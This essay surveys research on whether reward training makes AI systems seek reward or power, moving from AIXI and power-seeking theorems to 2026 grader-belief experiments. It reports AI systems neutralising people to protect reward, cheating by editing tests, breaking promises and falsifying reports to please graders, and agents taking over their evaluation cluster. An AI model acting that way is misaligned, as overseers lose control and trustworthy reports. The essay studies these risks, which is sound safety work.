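*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) calls this "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". It adds that an agent powerful enough to take over the world could protect its reward for the rest of its life by neutralising anyone able to interfere. More careful scoring wouldn't remove the incentive. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) points out that when we send a reward to show we are satisfied with something, the agent may conclude that sending the reward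 was what satisfied us, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

The prediction depends on the agent's prior and on how far ahead it looks. AIXI with a dogmatic prior that tampering is fatal would never try it. If the robot cared only about the next 20 hours, it could gain at most 4 points by succeeding, which is less than it would lose by trying.

The 2019 paper describes an exception called BoMAI, an agent with a short horizon that maximises reward only within the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its messages and types in its rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door. By the time BoMAI's actions can affect the outside world, it has already received all of the episode's reward, so power outside the room is of no use to it. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human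 mentor who helps it explore. Their proof assumes that the true environment is among BoMAI's hypotheses, which makes the agent about as impractical as AIXI, but it is still a clear example of an ideal agent with great ability and no reason to seek power.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Control can also be useful to an agent that doesn't care about reward. Suppose an agent is at a fork where the left branch leads to one final outcome, such as being switched off, and the right branch leads to three others. If four different rewards are assigned to the outcomes at random, each outcome is equally likely to get the highest one, so an agent that wants the best outcome goes right three times in four. If the right branch had 99 outcomes, the agent would go right 99% of the time.

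*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves general results of this kind for finite environments with suitable symmetries. For most reward functions in such an environment, the best policy keeps the agent alive and its options open. The paper measures an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions. If rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best of three outcomes is worth 3/4 on average and the best of two is worth 2/3. The result doesn't follow from this definition alone, since in one of the paper's examples the action that leads to a power of 3/4 is less likely to be optimal than the one that leads to 2/3.

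The agent doesn't have to be optimal either. In the example with the fork, an agent that always picked the worst outcome would also go right three times in four, because the lowest reward is as likely as the highest to be on that side. So would any agent that chose among the outcomes only by their rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorem to many such decision procedures. It calls them retargetable because changing a parameter, such as the reward function, redirects them to different outcomes.

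This extension is a good answer to the complaint that real systems aren't perfect maximisers, but the theorem still relies on counting reward functions, and developers don't pick theirs at random. The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If the three outcomes on the right are identical rooms, and every reward function in use gives them the same reward, there are only two distinct outcomes and the figure drops to one half.

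The theorem also assumes that the agent's behaviour follows from its reward function. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". He later argued in an essay that learned policies generally do not optimize that function.

### Reward as a training signal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner objects to treating reward as something a trained agent must want. The essay mainly concerns policy gradient methods, a common way to train networks with reward. The network takes an action, receives a score, and its parameters $\theta$ change by

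$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $A$ is how much better the reward was than expected, and $\alpha$ scales the step. The gradient is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely. Reward appears only in $A$, where it determines how far the parameters move and whether they move along the gradient or against it.

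Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training then strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so. These were probably about rubbish, and Turner sees no reason for them to have been about the button. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers the reward to the completed task when it can have only one, and he doesn't expect this robot to become one.

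Some learning methods are mathematically guaranteed to end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but the guarantees assume that the agent tries everything. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing its own button in each episode, it has only about a 1% chance of pressing it at all in 10,000 episodes. If it never presses the button, training never directly reinforces pressing it. Turner compares the robot to a person who has never taken cocaine and whose brain doesn't force them to travel across the world for it.

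Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. For example, if the only rewarded goal is also the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, yet people don't generally make that their main aim.

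He adds that a robot that already cared about rubbish and understood the button would avoid pressing it, because the resulting changes might make it stop caring about rubbish. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope notes that such a robot might still want control of the button so that nobody else could change its values, in which case it would be seeking power without seeking reward.

Turner grants that AIXI maximises reward and would kill people and take over its reward signal. He thinks this has little practical relevance because, as far as he knows, AIXI isn't the limit of any real system trained with reward. He also makes two concessions that became more important later. The first is that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce reasoning about reward, because such reasoning helps with all of them. The second is that he had not yet tried to analyse networks that begin reward training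 after pretraining on text, as language models do.

The best-known experiment supporting Turner's side used CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported on agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. They showed what is called goal misgeneralisation: they still played skilfully, but pursued a goal that had only coincided with the reward in training.

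An ideal reward maximiser in the same position would have considered both explanations of its rewards and could have tested them. Ordinary training does little to make a network do this. Even if the coin were elsewhere in one level out of 100, a network that always ran right would lose at most 1% of the reward.

CoinRun also shows how a trained agent can fail to be retargetable. Rewarding the agent for touching the coin or for reaching the right-hand wall would have produced much the same behaviour, even though the two reward functions favour different actions once the coin is moved. Brown and Young (2026) studied the problem on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using more than 100 training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features strongly influence what agents pursue, but wrote that the field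 still lacks a principled understanding of how training history determines this.

### Mistakes and ruthlessness

Turner's objection is weaker against systems that plan. If a program predicts the results of possible actions, scores each result with a reward function and takes the action with the best score, it is optimising reward while it runs. Shannon's chess machine and AIXI both work this way. Turner later added a note limiting his essay to methods without this kind of planning, though he thought its main lessons also applied to methods with it.

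A planner may still not want to tamper with its reward. A comment on *Physics of RL*, a post about when training produces reward-seeking, describes a hypothetical powerful AI system whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The system might seize its reward signal and set it to infinity, or it might leave the signal alone and force the user to exercise forever on pain of death, after dealing with anyone who could intervene. Only the first kind of system treats the reward process as part of the world that it can change. Hibbard's agents, which maximise a utility function over their own model of the environment, are like the second. If a learned system were also of the second kind, predicting that it would act like AIXI would be wrong in detail but roughly right about the danger.

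Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues more generally that an agent can make many mistakes and still pursue its goals ruthlessly. The chess program Leela Chess Zero, for example, misplays some endgames, but never out of pity for its opponent. Someone who modelled it as a perfect player would mispredict some of its moves but correctly predict that it takes every piece it can profitably take. Similarly, a frictionless model can correctly predict a skier's direction even if it gets the speed wrong.

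This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a system must be safe because its preferences are inconsistent or its errors vary from one attempt to the next. It doesn't show that a given network has a goal it would pursue ruthlessly. Leela's search optimizes only for winning, whereas a language model also has habits it learned from human writing, such as keeping promises. Researchers can measure how well those habits survive training on reward.

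### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader (the person or program that scores a model) rewards what the developers intend, a model that wants to please the grader behaves the same way as one that wants to do what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguish the two by changing what the model believes. The research was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

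They make two copies of a model and train each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, memos and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers Python code with list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list, while users prefer explicit loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. None of the documents describe how AI models respond, so the copies can't simply imitate an example. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks. Write $R$ for how often a copy uses comprehensions, $G$ for the grader's preference and $D$ for the other party's. The grader gap is

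$$R(G_{\text{compr.}}, D_{\text{loops}}) - R(G_{\text{loops}}, D_{\text{compr.}})$$

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader against the other party.

The documents have to describe a grader and users with conflicting preferences. If they described only the grader's preferences, a helpful model might guess that users shared them and change its style to please users. The researchers also avoid stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour.

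To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had separately trained on coding tasks, where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average grader gap on short Python problems was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

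The main experiment used four checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run rewarded capability and included no safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the average grader gap rose between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The rise was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on some of the other tasks. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented EU law, so a general increase in responsiveness to the documents cannot fully explain the rise.

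Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish the task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
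|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished made little difference. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made the model mostly honest. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

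These results are hard to reconcile with the view that reward only shapes habits. A model with a fixed habit of finishing tasks would keep it even after learning that the grader preferred honesty. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also gives more blatant examples. In one, the late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number and answered 4 because a stray block of data suggested that a grader was rewarding even numbers.

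However, the paper defines reward-seeking much more broadly than Turner does. Its definition covers any model that acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether the model values the reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The experiments also don't test whether a model would take control of its grader. The evidence that the gap grows comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked.

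In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, written during a training course, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect by applying the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reward training, and did not find it. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean the set-up was wrong.

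### Which training favours reward-seeking

Several groups now use equations from evolutionary biology to study how training spreads a behaviour. If a model shows a behaviour in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the log-odds of the behaviour are $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the simplest version, $L$ rises at a rate proportional to how much better the model scores when it shows the behaviour than when it doesn't. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in one attempt out of 1,000, and the resulting score advantage adds 0.01 to $L$ with each batch. The behaviour will reach half of all attempts after about 690 batches and 99.9% after about 1,380. If it began at one in a million, it would take about 1,380 batches to reach half.

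A behaviour can also spread without being rewarded itself. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewards only the quality of an action, but a trait that tends to accompany quality also becomes more common. The trait can't spread if no action shows it at the start, which agrees with Turner's point about the button that the robot never presses. The approach has had some success with real models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of this type to predict, from a model's behaviour before reward training, how much reward it will gain. The report fits one learning constant to a single run and compares the predictions with the results of 318 runs.

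The theory suggests why varied training might favour reward-seeking. Suppose developers train a system on 1,000 batches. With a single task, a trick that works only on that task gets 1,000 batches of practice. With 100 tasks, each such trick gets 10, while a general habit of working out what the grader checks can still improve on all 1,000. *Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy model. Reasoning about reward becomes dominant if it starts with an advantage that task-specific skills are slow to overcome, or if it improves faster than they do. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates.

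The post's author calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that practising one approach never helps with the other. The author also notes that reward-seeking need not appear even with endless training, because a model could in principle memorise a table of good actions for every training environment. Varied training environments should also favour any skill that transfers well. One commenter gives the example of arithmetic, which is useful almost everywhere and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

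*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers report that it holds up across several models and training methods. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, will favour strategies that work across environments, such as pursuing reward. Turner had allowed for this possibility when he wrote about broad curricula.

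Other strategies share this advantage. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour equally. Others include wanting a high score on the present task and wanting whatever makes developers keep and deploy the model. These motivations can produce the same behaviour during training, but they could lead to very different behaviour afterwards. A model that sincerely wanted to do what developers intend would score just as well, wherever the grader rewards exactly that.

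### An ideal agent or a product of training

The 2026 evidence fits a theory of how training selects behaviours better than it fits the model of an ideal reward maximiser. An ideal maximiser pursues reward from its first action and in every situation. But the o3 checkpoints became more responsive to the grader as training went on, and learning to cheat on coding tests changed gpt-oss-120b much more than Kimi K2.5. A theory of selection can explain such differences by how common a behaviour was at the start, how much it increased reward and how well it transferred.

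Reward-seeking can also be confined to certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic study from August 2026, in which researchers trained a version of Claude Opus on the most flawed training tasks they could find. The model cheated readily on graded tasks. On requests that didn't involve grading, it behaved no worse than ordinary Opus, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would comply with such requests if the prompt told it that it was being graded and a grader was clearly visible. AIXI pursues the same objective in every situation, so it is a poor guide to a system that pursues high scores only when it thinks it is being graded.

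Theory may still help when a model does pursue its score. The closest ideal agent is then probably BoMAI rather than AIXI, because reward training usually strengthens actions for what they earn within the same episode and gives a model little reason to care about reward in later ones. But present-day agents, unlike BoMAI, don't work in sealed rooms. If an agent can use the internet to raise its score before the episode ends, power in the outside world becomes useful to it again.

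*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) discusses an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Paul Christiano, who co-invented the training of language models on human feedback, thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He thinks the main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. An argument from AIXI would have predicted that agents would seize control of their evaluation, but so would a theory in which training had rewarded them for getting high scores by whatever method worked.

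The o3 experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the model became more capable as its reward training continued. A better test would be to start with equally capable models, train some on a narrow range of tasks and others on a wide range, and measure the grader gap in each. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts a larger gap after training on the wide range, while the theory of AIXI gives no reason to expect a difference.
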